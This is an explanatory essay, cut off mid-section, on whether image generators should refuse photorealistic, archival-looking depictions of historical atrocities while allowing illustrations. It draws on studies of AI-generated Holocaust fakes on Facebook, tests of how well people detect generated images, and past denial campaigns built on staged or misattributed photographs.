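# Photorealism versus illustration as a rule for AI images of historical atrocities

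## The proposed rule and the fake photographs behind it

Image generators turn a written request, or prompt, into a picture. The picture can be a pencil sketch, a painting or a photorealistic image, which looks like a photograph. Some people propose a rule for pictures of historical atrocities, such as the Holocaust, the Armenian genocide or the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33. Generators would illustrate these events but refuse to make anything that could pass for a photograph from the time. Much of the concern comes from fake photographs of Nazi concentration camps, which began to spread on Facebook in the spring of 2025.

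### What the rule allows and refuses

The proposed rule would have an image generator draw illustrations and visibly marked reconstructions of documented mass atrocities, but refuse to make pictures that a viewer could mistake for period photographs.

An illustration here is an image whose drawn, painted or otherwise stylised form shows that no camera recorded the scene. A reconstruction is a depiction, in any style, that someone makes afterwards from evidence or testimony and presents as a reconstruction. The refusal depends on what a viewer could believe, whatever the requester's intention, so a teacher who wants a realistic picture of a deportation for a lesson gets the same refusal as a spammer.

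Looser wordings allow whatever is "clearly reconstructed", which could mean a style or a label. An example is a grainy black-and-white image of a camp roll call with the words "AI reconstruction" along its lower edge. The generator refuses this image if the phrase means a style, because everything except the words imitates a photograph, but may produce it if the phrase means a label. Anyone can crop off a label and post the rest, whereas a charcoal drawing is still recognizable as a drawing after cropping. The full wording doesn't settle whether a label is enough either, because the roll call is visibly marked when it leaves the generator, but an hour later a viewer could mistake a cropped copy for a period photograph.

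Early in 2026, Sagit Alkobi Fishman, a doctoral candidate in communication at Bar-Ilan University, came close to proposing the rule in *What Kind of Fiction Can Holocaust Memory Bear*. Alkobi Fishman called for a clear line between images that work as conscious illustrations and images that stand in for documentation but have no source. The essay's main comparison is with *Eva Stories*, a 2019 Instagram series that retold the diary of Eva Heyman, a thirteen-year-old whom the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz, as if she had owned a smartphone. Viewers of the series know they are watching an invention, but nothing in a generated camp photograph shows that it is invented. Alkobi Fishman argues that a label does not solve this, because the picture still looks like a photograph and still shapes how people imagine the event.

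That is an argument for judging the image by its look instead of trusting a caption, but a weaker one for using illustration. *Eva Stories* is live-action video with actors, as photorealistic as anything an AI generator makes. The smartphone in it keeps it from passing as a record of 1944.

The proposed rule is milder than a ban because it still allows illustrations. In October 2024, Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, director of the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, found that commercial generators already made Holocaust images somewhat difficult to produce, though users could easily get around the blocks. In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, Richardson-Walden expressed some relief at this but asked whether the Holocaust would fade from public consciousness if everyday tools could not depict it. Allowing illustrations is one way to address that concern.

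### How an archive knows that a photograph is genuine

A photograph needs more than an old look to count as evidence. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* defines the term as the quality of being genuine and free from tampering, which archivists infer from a record's physical characteristics, structure, content and context. The ink on a document, for instance, must be as old as the document is purported to be. Archivists also rely heavily on provenance, which covers the circumstances of an item's creation and its chain of custody, meaning the people and institutions that have held it since. Even a genuine record can mislead about what happened.

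Historians know who took the photographs in the Auschwitz Album, who held them and who appears in them. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Auschwitz Album (The Lili Jacob Album)*, two SS men, Bernhard Walter and Ernst Hofmann, photographed Jews from Hungary as they arrived at Auschwitz-Birkenau in 1944, and their office arranged 197 of the pictures in an album. In April 1945 Lili Jacob, a survivor of one of those transports, found a copy in a nightstand in an abandoned SS barrack at the Dora-Mittelbau camp. She recognised herself, her rabbi and her two younger brothers, whom the SS had murdered shortly after the photograph was taken. She kept the album for decades, brought it to the Frankfurt Auschwitz trial in 1964, where it helped to convict an SS man visible in the pictures, and gave it to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, in 1980. Historians also know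 that the album is partial. Its SS makers titled it "Resettlement of the Jews from Hungary", and it shows no corpses, starvation or gassing.

Even a genuine photograph can carry a false caption for decades. "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa", in which a German aims a pistol at a man kneeling beside a mass grave, became famous in 1961 under the name of the wrong city. DW's *Holocaust photo* (2025) recounts that the historian Jürgen Matthäus corrected the location after the Washington museum received the war diaries of Walter Materna, an Austrian soldier. The diaries included a better print, with an inscription on the back naming the citadel of Berdychiv and the date 28 July 1941. Materna's entry for that day described the murder of hundreds of Jews at the same pit. The correction relied on evidence from outside the image, and a generated picture has no earlier print, diary or chain of owners to provide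 such evidence.

Photographs of the killing itself are rare, partly because the perpetrators tried to prevent them. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, forbade pictures of mass executions in November 1941 and again in April 1942. According to *The Camera as Weapon*, a study of Holocaust photography, he also ordered commanders to look for private pictures among their own men and to send official ones to Berlin undeveloped, as top secret documents. Many men photographed the shootings anyway, as *Ordinary Men, Extraordinary Photos* notes, which is why images like the one from Berdychiv exist.

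There is far less photographic evidence of the gas chambers at Birkenau. Yad Vashem counts only four photographs that depict the process of mass killing there. Members of the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to burn the bodies, took them secretly in 1944 while others kept watch, and the resistance smuggled the film out. One shows only the shadows of trees, because the photographer had no time to aim. Another shows naked women running, and a smuggled note, a survivor's account and maps of the camp are needed to establish that they are running towards the gas chambers. Such gaps are to be expected where perpetrators control both the place and the cameras, and they leave room for invention.

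Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann, who teaches communication at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came across one such invention on Facebook in January 2026. It showed a nurse carrying a smiling girl between barbed-wire fences, supposedly at the Ravensbrück women's camp. In Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth*, he explains that he could find almost nothing verifiable about the nurse, only other posts telling the same story. The landscape also looked quite different from the one in the very few surviving photographs of Ravensbrück, which include 92 in an SS album from 1940–41. Few Facebook users could check the nurse's story and the landscape in this way.

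### The wave of fakes since 2025

The nurse is an example of what critics call "AI slop," low-quality generated images and text that accounts post in bulk. In May 2025, journalists at the Israeli outlet Newsru.co.il noticed Facebook pages full of short biographies of Holocaust victims, each with a flawless portrait. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) dated the surge to late April and early May and identified nearly a dozen similar pages, which published between 10 and 50 posts a day. Many names came from Yad Vashem's public database of victims, but the life stories attached to them were invented. Posts about a Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in Kraków in 1928, used several different portraits. The database lists two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909, neither of them in Kraków.

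Money is a large part of why people make these images. Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays selected accounts for engagement, and Provereno put the usual rate at about $0.0065 per reaction, comment or share. At that rate, one successful post with 9,600 likes, almost 1,270 comments and more than 970 shares would have earned about $77. Most creators make $10 to $20 a day, which is little in a rich country but more attractive in many of the countries where the programme runs. A BBC investigation later in 2025 traced many of the images to a group of creators in Pakistan who worked closely together. One of them posted screenshots claiming $20,000 in earnings from such schemes. Provereno had found no sign of common management behind the pages it examined. Both findings can be true, because creators can copy one another's successes without central control.

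When the BBC asked Meta about several of these accounts, the company removed them for spam and inauthentic behaviour. A spokesperson said the fake images themselves did not violate Meta's content policies.

Political motives are harder to measure. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation behind the Buchenwald memorial, pointed to generated pictures of well-fed prisoners that make the camps seem tolerable. Mykola Makhortykh, a scholar of AI and Holocaust memory, is more cautious about motives because many posters are anonymous. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh supposes that their aims range from self-expression to profit to denial. The commercial operation is better documented because it leaves behind payment schemes, page histories and instructional videos. Deniers can also use pictures that were made for money. Pawel Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial told the BBC that people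 had already begun to dismiss photographs on the memorial's own Facebook page as AI-generated.

Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) that new examples were still appearing, once a minute on some sites. By August 2026 the pages had moved on to living survivors. William Summers, a fact-checker at the Australian agency AAP, showed Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, a vintage-looking portrait presented as him at eight. Kraus replied that it was not him and that he wore glasses at that age. Summers reports in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* that the accompanying text also gave the wrong country of birth and falsely said Kraus was sent to Auschwitz.

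### The memorials' open letter

On 13 January 2026 more than 30 German memorials, archives and foundations published an open letter to the social media platforms. The signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and Neuengamme. In the version on the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's page, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), they ask platform operators to do five things:

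1. Act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Shut the accounts that spread it out of all payment programmes.
4. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it where the label is missing.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

All five demands concern what happens after a picture exists. The letter contains no request to the companies that build image generators, and it does not distinguish between photorealism and illustration. An unlabelled watercolour would violate the fourth demand, and a labelled fake photograph would satisfy it, though it might still violate the first. The signatories write that AI can serve historical and political education, and they call for ethical standards for it. The rule about style, which would apply when a picture is generated, is therefore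 one possible answer to their complaint, but they have not endorsed it.

Two weeks after the letter, Groschek said that no American company had replied, while TikTok wanted to cut the accounts off from payments. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* reports that Meta then told German television that it had deleted some accounts and that spotting generated content was technically challenging. TikTok said that it was testing watermarks and metadata.

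### One hundred posts from the summer of 2026

Until then the memorials had mostly individual sightings to go on. Benjamin Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026) supplied the first numbers for the Hamburg memorials, from 50 images and 50 videos that 60 accounts posted on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Possin first took every available post from a search for Neuengamme, the camp near Hamburg. He then filled the sample with posts from general searches for concentration camps and posts Facebook's algorithm suggested, limiting how much any one account could contribute.

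Meta had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, with a rate of 52% for still images and only 16% for videos. Account holders had labelled some of the rest, but 56% of the posts had no label from either source. On one post in five, users had pointed out that the content was AI-generated.

For a rule about style, the more useful part is how the posts looked. Possin sorted them by their dominant style:

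| Style | What it looks like | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | Close to reality, as a newspaper might print it | 49% |
| Hyperrealism | Sharp, dramatically lit, like a film | 38% |
| Archival realism | Simulated grain, frayed edges or other wear | 9% |
| Art style | Collage, for example | 4% |

Most still images fell under photorealism, and most videos under hyperrealism. The stills imitate historical photographs, while the videos resemble feature films, with polished camera movements and obvious staging. The 9% for archival realism understates how many posts were made to look old, because Possin used that category only where a picture simulated wear or poor quality. Across the whole sample, 61 posts were in black and white and 7 in sepia. The captions also helped the posts seem authentic, with a median length of 104 words and a specific place named in 82% of them.

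A strict version of the rule would have stopped nearly all of the stills. The videos are a harder case because the rule's wording depends on whether a viewer would take them for footage from 1945. A colour sequence that looks like a polished war film is photorealistic, but it is not obvious that a viewer would make that mistake.

The sample is small and not random, so it cannot show how common such posts are, on Facebook or elsewhere. Because of its starting point, its mix of camps cannot be generalised, and only 15 posts are set in Neuengamme, too few to say much about that camp either. It would also miss any fake good enough to deceive the researcher, and it does not measure whether people believed the posts. The median post had 115 likes and none went viral, so Possin sees the problem as the quantity of material. He also concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they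 play it down, since comradeship among prisoners was the most frequent theme and only 11% of posts showed dead or badly injured prisoners.

### Four claims on which the rule depends

1. **Viewers take photorealistic images for records.** The makers of the fakes evidently count on it, and the captions encourage it. But the users who called out the AI under a fifth of Possin's posts were not fooled, and counts of posts cannot reveal how many others were.
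2. **Viewers do not take illustrations for records.** If they do, or if a drawing can mislead just as badly without posing as a record, the permitted half of the rule is less safe than it looks. Four posts in an art style are too few to test this.
3. **A generator can tell the two apart.** Possin, sorting finished posts by hand, found that his categories sometimes overlapped. A generator would have to draw the line automatically, for every request.
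4. **Refusal reduces the harm.** This requires that people who meet a refusal give up or settle for a drawing, when they could reword the prompt or switch to another program. Only one of Possin's 50 still images bore the watermark of an AI company, so for the rest there is no telling whose refusal would have mattered.

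## What makes a generated picture pass as an archival photograph

To pass as a photograph from the time, a generated picture has to be photorealistic and also look archival, with monochrome, grain, wear or an old-style caption that makes it seem to come from the period. The proposed rule treats these as one property, but a picture can have either without the other. For example, a sharp colour image of a camp roll call looks like a photograph but not one from 1944, while an engraving of a market looks old but not like a photograph.

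### A ladder of styles

The table below orders five styles by how closely they resemble a period photograph.

| Style | Looks like a photograph? | Looks like its period? | What a viewer could wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing | No | Only with aged paper or an old manner | A witness drew it |
| Painting | Rarely | Only in an old manner | The painter saw the event |
| Film still | Yes | In costumes and sets | Events looked like this |
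| Modern colour photograph | Yes | No | It is a colourised original |
| Grainy monochrome print | Yes | Yes | A photographer was there |

The risk of a generated image being mistaken for a historical record is greatest for monochrome prints, but other styles carry it too. Prisoners drew in the camps, and a generated charcoal sketch on yellowed paper could pass as one of their drawings. The rule would allow the sketch because it imitates a drawing rather than a photograph.

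Paintings can also pass as photographs. Hausken (2024), in *Photorealism versus photography*, points out that photorealism began as a style of painting in the late 1960s, when artists such as Richard Estes and Chuck Close imitated photographs by hand. A generator that accepted every request for "a painting" would therefore produce some pictures that look like photographs.

Film stills show that photorealistic styles belong to particular periods. Hausken draws on the film scholar Julie Turnock, who found that special-effects artists imitate what a camera records rather than what an eye sees. They add effects such as lens flare, and much of their work still copies the cinematography of the 1970s. An archival look imitates an older camera in the same way. Grain and fading are therefore stylistic choices, and a generator can add them to a scene that no one photographed.

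A modern colour photograph of a 1944 scene is the hardest of the five to classify. Few viewers would take it for an untouched print from the war, but it can mislead them about how much anyone knows. Archaeologists have argued over this for years, because some of them build photorealistic images of places that vanished long before cameras existed. According to one survey that Hausken quotes, "people tend to think of such images as the truth about the past". The information scientist Isto Huvila adds that these images can make archaeologists seem to know more than they do. They can mislead even though nobody believes a camera was present, because a photorealistic image has to show every face, wall and shadow, while a drawing can leave blank whatever the evidence does not settle.

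Whether a rule should refuse the colour photograph depends on whether it is meant to protect the photographic record or to keep people from mistaking invented details for known facts.

### Why viewers treat a photograph as a trace

Hausken separates two functions of photography. A photograph depicts things, as a drawing does, but it also lets people detect them, because the camera recorded light from whatever was in front of it. People can check a photograph of an uncle to see which shirt he was wearing or whether he was still in his old flat, even if the photographer cared about neither. Lili Jacob could find her murdered brothers in the Auschwitz Album for the same reason. A generated crowd contains no such record, so nobody can find a relative in it, however convincing the faces are.

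As early as the mid-nineteenth century, viewers thought that paintings idealised reality while photographs were "unmediated" witnesses of history, according to Meier (2025) in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency. Even then, photographs were not fully unmediated, because long exposures forced the people in front of the camera to hold still. By the First World War, photographers were also altering pictures. Meier's examples are a British photograph of soldiers in a captured German trench, which may have been staged because the soldiers look so relaxed, and an Australian photograph from Passchendaele with a doctored sky.

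Pawel Sawicki of the Auschwitz Memorial worries about photorealistic fakes because of the same expectation. In Ynetnews, Ebbrecht-Hartmann reports Sawicki's view that people have long read a photograph as evidence that a real photographer was present at a specific time and place. A generated image benefits from that habit, although viewers can examine only what the model put there.

### What the caption and the account add

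A picture rarely has to persuade anyone by itself. Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *KI-Bilder untergraben das Gedenken* describes a Facebook post in which an emaciated man plays the violin in a crowd of other starving men. The tone and composition suggest a historical photograph of camp prisoners, but only the caption identifies the place and event, saying that he is accompanying fellow prisoners to the gas chambers of Auschwitz. Many users wrote that the picture had moved them.

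The name of the account can also help a picture pass as archival. The picture of the nurse at Ravensbrück came from a page called "Threads of Time", with a caption that named her and placed her on a death march. CBS News reports that a fake picture of the Flossenbürg camp appeared on a page that promised "true, human stories from the darkest chapters of the past". A commenter eventually recognized that the picture of the nurse was fake but still accepted the unverified story, writing: "True story. Completely fake AI image." A drawing of the nurse with the same caption might have spread the story just as well.

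Professionals rely on context too. In April 2023 the jury of the Sony World Photography Awards gave a prize to a black-and-white picture of two women by Boris Eldagsen, who refused it and explained that AI had generated the image. Two years earlier a photojournalism festival in Perpignan screened *The Book of Veles*, in which Jonas Bendiksen had placed computer-generated people and animals into photographs of a North Macedonian town. Hausken describes both cases. In each, a respected institution expected photographs and so took the images it received for photographs.

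Genre also matters. Hausken shows this with four photorealistic pictures that Amnesty International generated in 2023 to mark the anniversary of police violence in Colombia. Three show single figures close up, against flames or lines of police, and resemble political posters. The fourth, which many of the critics singled out, shows officers gripping a distressed woman in a narrow street, and resembles a news photograph of an event in progress. All four had campaign text printed across them, so neither the text nor the degree of realism explains why the fourth drew more criticism. Amnesty had used generated pictures to protect the identities of real protesters, and later regretted doing so.

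A rule about style would not help with genuine photographs that carry a false caption, like the one from Berdychiv.

### Generators often add the archival look unasked

Someone who wants a fake archival photograph can ask for grain and monochrome, but some models produce monochrome photographs even when the prompt mentions only a decade. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) measured this with HistVis, a set of 30,000 generated images.

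They wrote 100 short prompts about activities people have done in many periods, such as farming, praying or listening to music. Each followed the template "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and mentioned no style, event or famous person. They combined the activities with ten periods: the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. They had three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each produce ten images for every combination, or 1,000 images per model and period.

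A classifier sorted the results into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had trained it on 6,400 pictures from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, and it was right about 90% of the time on 1,600 others. They relabelled photographs with very little colour as monochrome. To measure how far a model favours one style, they defined a Visual Style Dominance score:

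VSD(m, t) = maxₛ Pₘ(s | t)

Here *m* is the model, *t* is the period, *s* is a style, and Pₘ(s | t) is the share of the model's images for that period that are in that style. The score is the share of the most common style. If 820 of a model's 1,000 images for the 1910s are monochrome photographs, the model scores 0.82 for that decade.

| Decade in the prompt | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
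|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.75 monochrome | 0.82 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1930s | 0.77 monochrome | 0.79 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1950s | 0.50 monochrome* | 0.54 monochrome | 0.66 monochrome |
| 1970s | 0.91 colour photograph | 0.85 colour photograph | 0.33 colour photograph* |
| 1990s | 0.95 colour photograph | 0.96 colour photograph | 0.50 illustration |

\* The lead over the next style was not statistically significant.

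The Armenian genocide and the Ukrainian famine both fall in decades for which all three models mostly produced monochrome photographs. The study did not cover the 1940s, but monochrome was the most common style for both the 1930s and the 1950s, though less clearly for the 1950s.

The date in the prompt strongly affects the style of the picture. When the prompt named only "the 20th century", FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 mostly returned colour photographs, with scores of 0.83 and 0.66. For the seventeenth century they returned paintings, and Stable Diffusion XL returned engravings. The models seem to have learned what pictures from each period look like and to apply that style to any scene set in it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe historical periods as visually "hard-coded" by the way people documented them at the time. A teacher who types "a family leaving their village in 1915" may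 therefore get an imitation of an old photograph without having asked for one.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also tried to change the default, though only on Stable Diffusion XL. They asked for "a photorealistic image" of each activity and added a negative prompt to steer the model away from black-and-white pictures. Monochrome lost its lead in all three of the earlier decades. Paintings, rather than colour photographs, replaced it in the 1910s and 1930s, with scores of 0.78 and 0.51, and illustrations did in the 1950s, with 0.82. Engravings still led for the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries.

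The model's pictures had accidentally moved closer to styles that the proposed rule allows. But they did not match the prompt, so a company could not rely on a few added words to keep its pictures from looking archival.

The study is limited as evidence about atrocity images because its prompts describe everyday life and the classifier measured colour but not grain, scratches or faded edges. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also did not test the newer commercial models, which may follow instructions about style more closely.

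Images that looked archival could still have inaccurate contents. An automated check for anachronisms, which agreed with human judges 75% of the time, flagged a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 1930s. One model put a laptop in that decade. Such mistakes reveal a fake to anyone who notices them, but a wrong uniform or fence is harder to spot than a laptop.

### How well people tell generated pictures from photographs

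In October 2024 Marina Amaral, an artist who colours black-and-white photographs, still believed that she could recognise fake historical pictures by eye. Generated images often had glitches such as extra fingers. Amaral was more worried about other viewers, and observed in Taipei Times (2024) that the pictures often show events that happened before photography or that few people documented. Viewers then have little to compare them with.

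Experiments since then suggest that most people do only moderately well. The largest, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), tested 50,444 participants on 450 generated pictures of people and 149 genuine photographs. It defines a picture as more photorealistic the less accurately people can tell it from a photograph. This suits the proposed rule, which also depends on what a viewer could believe. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* reports overall scores of 76% correct on generated images and 74% on photographs, where guessing would give about 50%. The test was harder than everyday viewing in one respect, because Kamali and colleagues chose their images from more than 3,000 and left out those that looked generated at first glance.

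Other experiments vary widely. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz from August 2024. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used only difficult cases. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested faces. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested the kind of pictures people submit in consumer and insurance disputes.

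| Experiment | Participants | Generated pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 50,444 | People, from 2024 models | 76% on generated, 74% on genuine |
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | Mixed subjects, from 2024 and older models | 62% |
| Pavão | 165 | Hard cases from Midjourney | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits from mid-2025 models | 85.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Damaged goods, receipts and similar, from six models | 64.8% |

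Subject matter explains part of the spread. People are good at faces, and participants in the quiz that Roca and colleagues studied did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes. But Pavão's low figure also comes from portraits, so the selection of images matters at least as much.

Detection depends even more on which model made the picture. Participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The last three rates are close to chance. Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested 104 people on landscapes, buildings and interiors, and according to Tan and colleagues also found that detection fell substantially for more advanced models. Newer generators have probably not made detection easier.

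None of these tests focused on pictures that imitate old photographs, which may well be harder to catch. In Kim and Kim's study, participants using phones did better by about 4 percentage points if they looked for odd textures, and by about 2.4 points if they looked for a painting-like appearance. Grain, blur and lack of colour would hide some of those clues. Roca and colleagues found that the most deceptive fakes looked realistic but unprofessional. The two generated images that fooled the most people came from a model given an existing picture as well as a text prompt. Anyone can give such a model a genuine camp photograph.

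People who know the originals can still spot some fakes easily. Ebbrecht-Hartmann noticed the symmetry of the Ravensbrück picture and how confidently the women look at the camera, and he cites the media scholar Roland Meyer, who calls image generators "cliché amplifiers". DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (July 2025) reported that many users could identify such images as fake but others were deceived. Symmetry is also only a default, which a user can override by asking for a crooked frame.

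In Kim and Kim's study, people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones. Accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age, or about 18 points over thirty years. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with 125 participants, 36 of whom were exceptionally good at recognising faces, and concludes that most people overrate their ability to spot generated faces.

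All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. A person scrolling through Facebook gets no such warning, so the scores probably overstate how well people spot them there.

Viewers also mistake genuine photographs for generated ones, which matters just as much to an archive. Tan and colleagues found that participants rejected 35.8% of the real photographs, including more than half of the real receipts. In the quiz that Roca and colleagues studied, the three most misjudged images were genuine photographs from the United States National Archives. The most misjudged, which only 12.6% of viewers accepted as real, shows American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter.

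Training can help people tell real images from generated ones. *Generative AI literacy training* (2026) describes a trial in which 32 intelligence analysts started at 72% accuracy and gained nine percentage points. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the real images, although the size of that effect is very uncertain with so few analysts.

### Memory and drawings

Detection scores measure whether a viewer judges a picture correctly at one moment. The viewer might learn that a picture is fake and still remember the scene, or forget the correction and remember only the picture. Tan and colleagues, concerned about wrongful accusations, cite Iannuzzi and colleagues (2026) on how fabricated evidence can induce false memories. If fake photographs have a similar effect on memories of public events, a correction in the comments will come too late for some people, and accuracy figures understate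 the harm.

Replacing photorealistic images with illustrations would protect memory only if illustrations distort it less. A drawing could distort memory even if viewers don't mistake it for a record, since people can remember scenes from films they knew were fiction.

*Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the rule's second claim, that viewers do not mistake illustrations for records. The researchers split 292 people in the United Kingdom into four groups, one for each combination of high or low realism and high or low emotional content. Each group saw disinformation images, some generated and some not, for ten seconds each. Participants judged the more realistic generated images to be authentic more often than the less realistic ones, but with less confidence.

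That partly supports the claim, because it shows that a less realistic look makes people more suspicious. But a clumsy imitation of a photograph also looks unrealistic, and it differs from a charcoal drawing that isn't meant to look like a photograph. The experiment compared degrees of realism rather than comparing photographs with drawings, so it leaves the claim largely open. It also measured whether people thought AI had made an image, and someone can know that a drawing is AI-generated and still believe what it shows.

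In this experiment, emotional content made no significant difference to these judgements, though it may still explain why people share pictures of weeping children behind barbed wire.

### When a genuine photograph lies underneath

So far the choice has been between a record and an invention. Many pictures are a mixture, and the rule handles them badly.

A colourised photograph is the mildest case. The original recorded the people and the place, while a person or program chose the colours. Hausken's idea of detection helps identify what survives. A historian can still count the people on the platform and read the sign behind them, but can't learn the colour of a coat. "Restoration" with a generator can change more. If the program sharpens a blurred face by inventing eyes and a mouth, the result may look clearer than the original but be useless for identifying the person. A strict rule against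 photorealistic output would prohibit both colourisation and restoration, even for a family that wants to repair its only picture of a grandmother. A more careful rule would depend on which parts of the photograph the program redrew.

Small edits are more dangerous, because most of the picture is real. Alina Bothe, a historian at the Free University of Berlin, has assembled a digital catalogue of photographs of Nazi deportations with a team. According to Deutschlandfunk Kultur, she says wholly generated pictures cause fewer problems than genuine ones in which someone has changed a few details. She finds it hard to be certain about the altered photographs, and often she can decide only from the historical context.

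Ordinary viewers do no better. Some of the images Roca and colleagues studied were photographs in which software had chosen an area or object at random, described it and replaced it with a generated version. Participants spotted these less than half the time, although almost all the other generated images in the quiz were easier to spot.

Commercial software can also alter old photographs. For *AnachroBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice historical errors, researchers collected 8,456 photographs from 1870 to 1929, kept 3,489 after filtering, and used a Google model to insert objects from later periods. The project shows that such edits are now routine enough to carry out in bulk. It does not show how the model would treat a photograph of an atrocity, because the filter had removed violent pictures.

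An edit can also avoid the rule because of how people word their requests. Someone who uploads a photograph of a deportation and types "remove the man on the left" has not asked for an atrocity scene, so the generator could refuse only if it recognised the photograph. Once the edit has been made, the best protection is the original. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-image detectors, accepts a documented comparison with the unedited picture as proof that AI was involved. Catalogues like Bothe's make such comparisons possible, but only for photographs that someone has found and published.

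Portraits of real victims pose a different problem because a fake can replace a genuine photograph, where one exists. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes a Facebook page called "90's History", which copied names, dates and life stories from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and added generated black-and-white faces. The Memorial had shared a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, but the page replaced it with a polished, stylised image. The page also invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered at the camp.

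A generator that screens for camps, corpses and executions would not block a picture of a woman's face or a child's birthday, since neither subject is an atrocity. To block such pictures, it would have to recognise the names or refuse every portrait that looks archival. A pencil portrait of Waterman-de Jong would solve only part of the problem. It would not pass as her photograph, but it would still put a face she never had beside a true account of her life.

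## How deniers have used staged and misattributed photographs

Deniers exploited false photographs long before anyone could generate one, and they rarely had to make the pictures themselves. Filmmakers, editors and curators who wanted the public to care about the victims supplied them, by staging a scene or by printing a genuine photograph under the wrong caption. Such a picture usually comes to serve denial in four steps:

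1. Someone stages or picks out a striking photograph that does not show the event.
2. The photograph loses its caption, or gains a false one, and circulates as a record of the event.
3. Someone discovers where it really came from and says so in public.
4. Deniers offer the discovery as proof that the event was an invention too.

A misattributed photograph does not show that an atrocity never happened. Removing it from the evidence still leaves the documents, the testimony and the graves. But many people know an atrocity mainly through one or two famous pictures, so the deniers' argument can seem stronger to them than it is.

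### The crucified women of "Auction of Souls"

Aurora Mardiganian survived the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and described the deaths of her family in a 1918 book, *Ravished Armenia*. An American company made the book into a 1919 silent film, later retitled *Auction of Souls*. The film's most famous image shows a row of women on crosses. The film historian Anthony Slide believes the crew shot it on the beach at Santa Barbara, California. No complete print survives, although a 25-minute montage turned up in the late 1990s.

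AAP's *"Crucified" photo is not of actual Armenian event* (2020) traced a version of the film still on Facebook, where it had drawn more than 11,500 likes and 4,900 shares across several posts. The caption printed across it included the words "real photos of real women" and ended with "This is Islam", so at least some of the people who spread it were more interested in attacking Muslims than in remembering Armenians. Carla Garapedian of the Armenian Film Foundation told AAP that the women were actresses on a Californian set, and that eyewitnesses had described killers impaling women, but that crucifixion as the film depicts it did not take place. Viewers who believe the still is real are therefore misled about how the women were killed, as well as about whether anyone photographed the killing.

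This still looks like a real archival photograph because the crew shot it only a few years after the events, with the cameras and film of the time. It lacks the polish or colour that makes most film stills recognisable. Cinema audiences in 1919 knew they were watching a reenactment, but someone who sees a single frame on Facebook has no indication that it was staged.

The Azerbaijani website Faktyoxla Lab, which refers to the "so-called Armenian genocide", uses the discovery to discredit Mardiganian's account. Its article, presented as a fact-check, opens with the same finding as AAP's, that the picture comes from *Auction of Souls*. It then turns to the book the film was based on, and then to Mardiganian, whom it calls a "witness" in quotation marks. The website argues that her story is too unlikely to be true: a girl of fourteen escapes from slavery twice and walks 1,500 kilometres to Erzurum,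 which "for some reason" was in Russian hands. The Russians held the city because they were at war with the Ottoman Empire and had captured it in February 1916.

Only the article's first finding, about the photograph, is sound. The rest is disbelief about one survivor, and the article never addresses the other evidence for the genocide. A reader who checks the claim about the photograph will find it correct and may therefore trust the rest.

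### Photographs of the wrong famine

Very few photographs exist of the famine of 1932–33, which Ukrainians call the Holodomor. *Holodomor, 1932-1933* (Babij, 2020) explains why by comparing this famine with the one that struck parts of Russia and Ukraine in 1921–23. During the earlier famine, Lenin's government admitted Western relief organisations, which took hundreds of photographs of starving children and piled corpses because they needed them for reports and fundraising.

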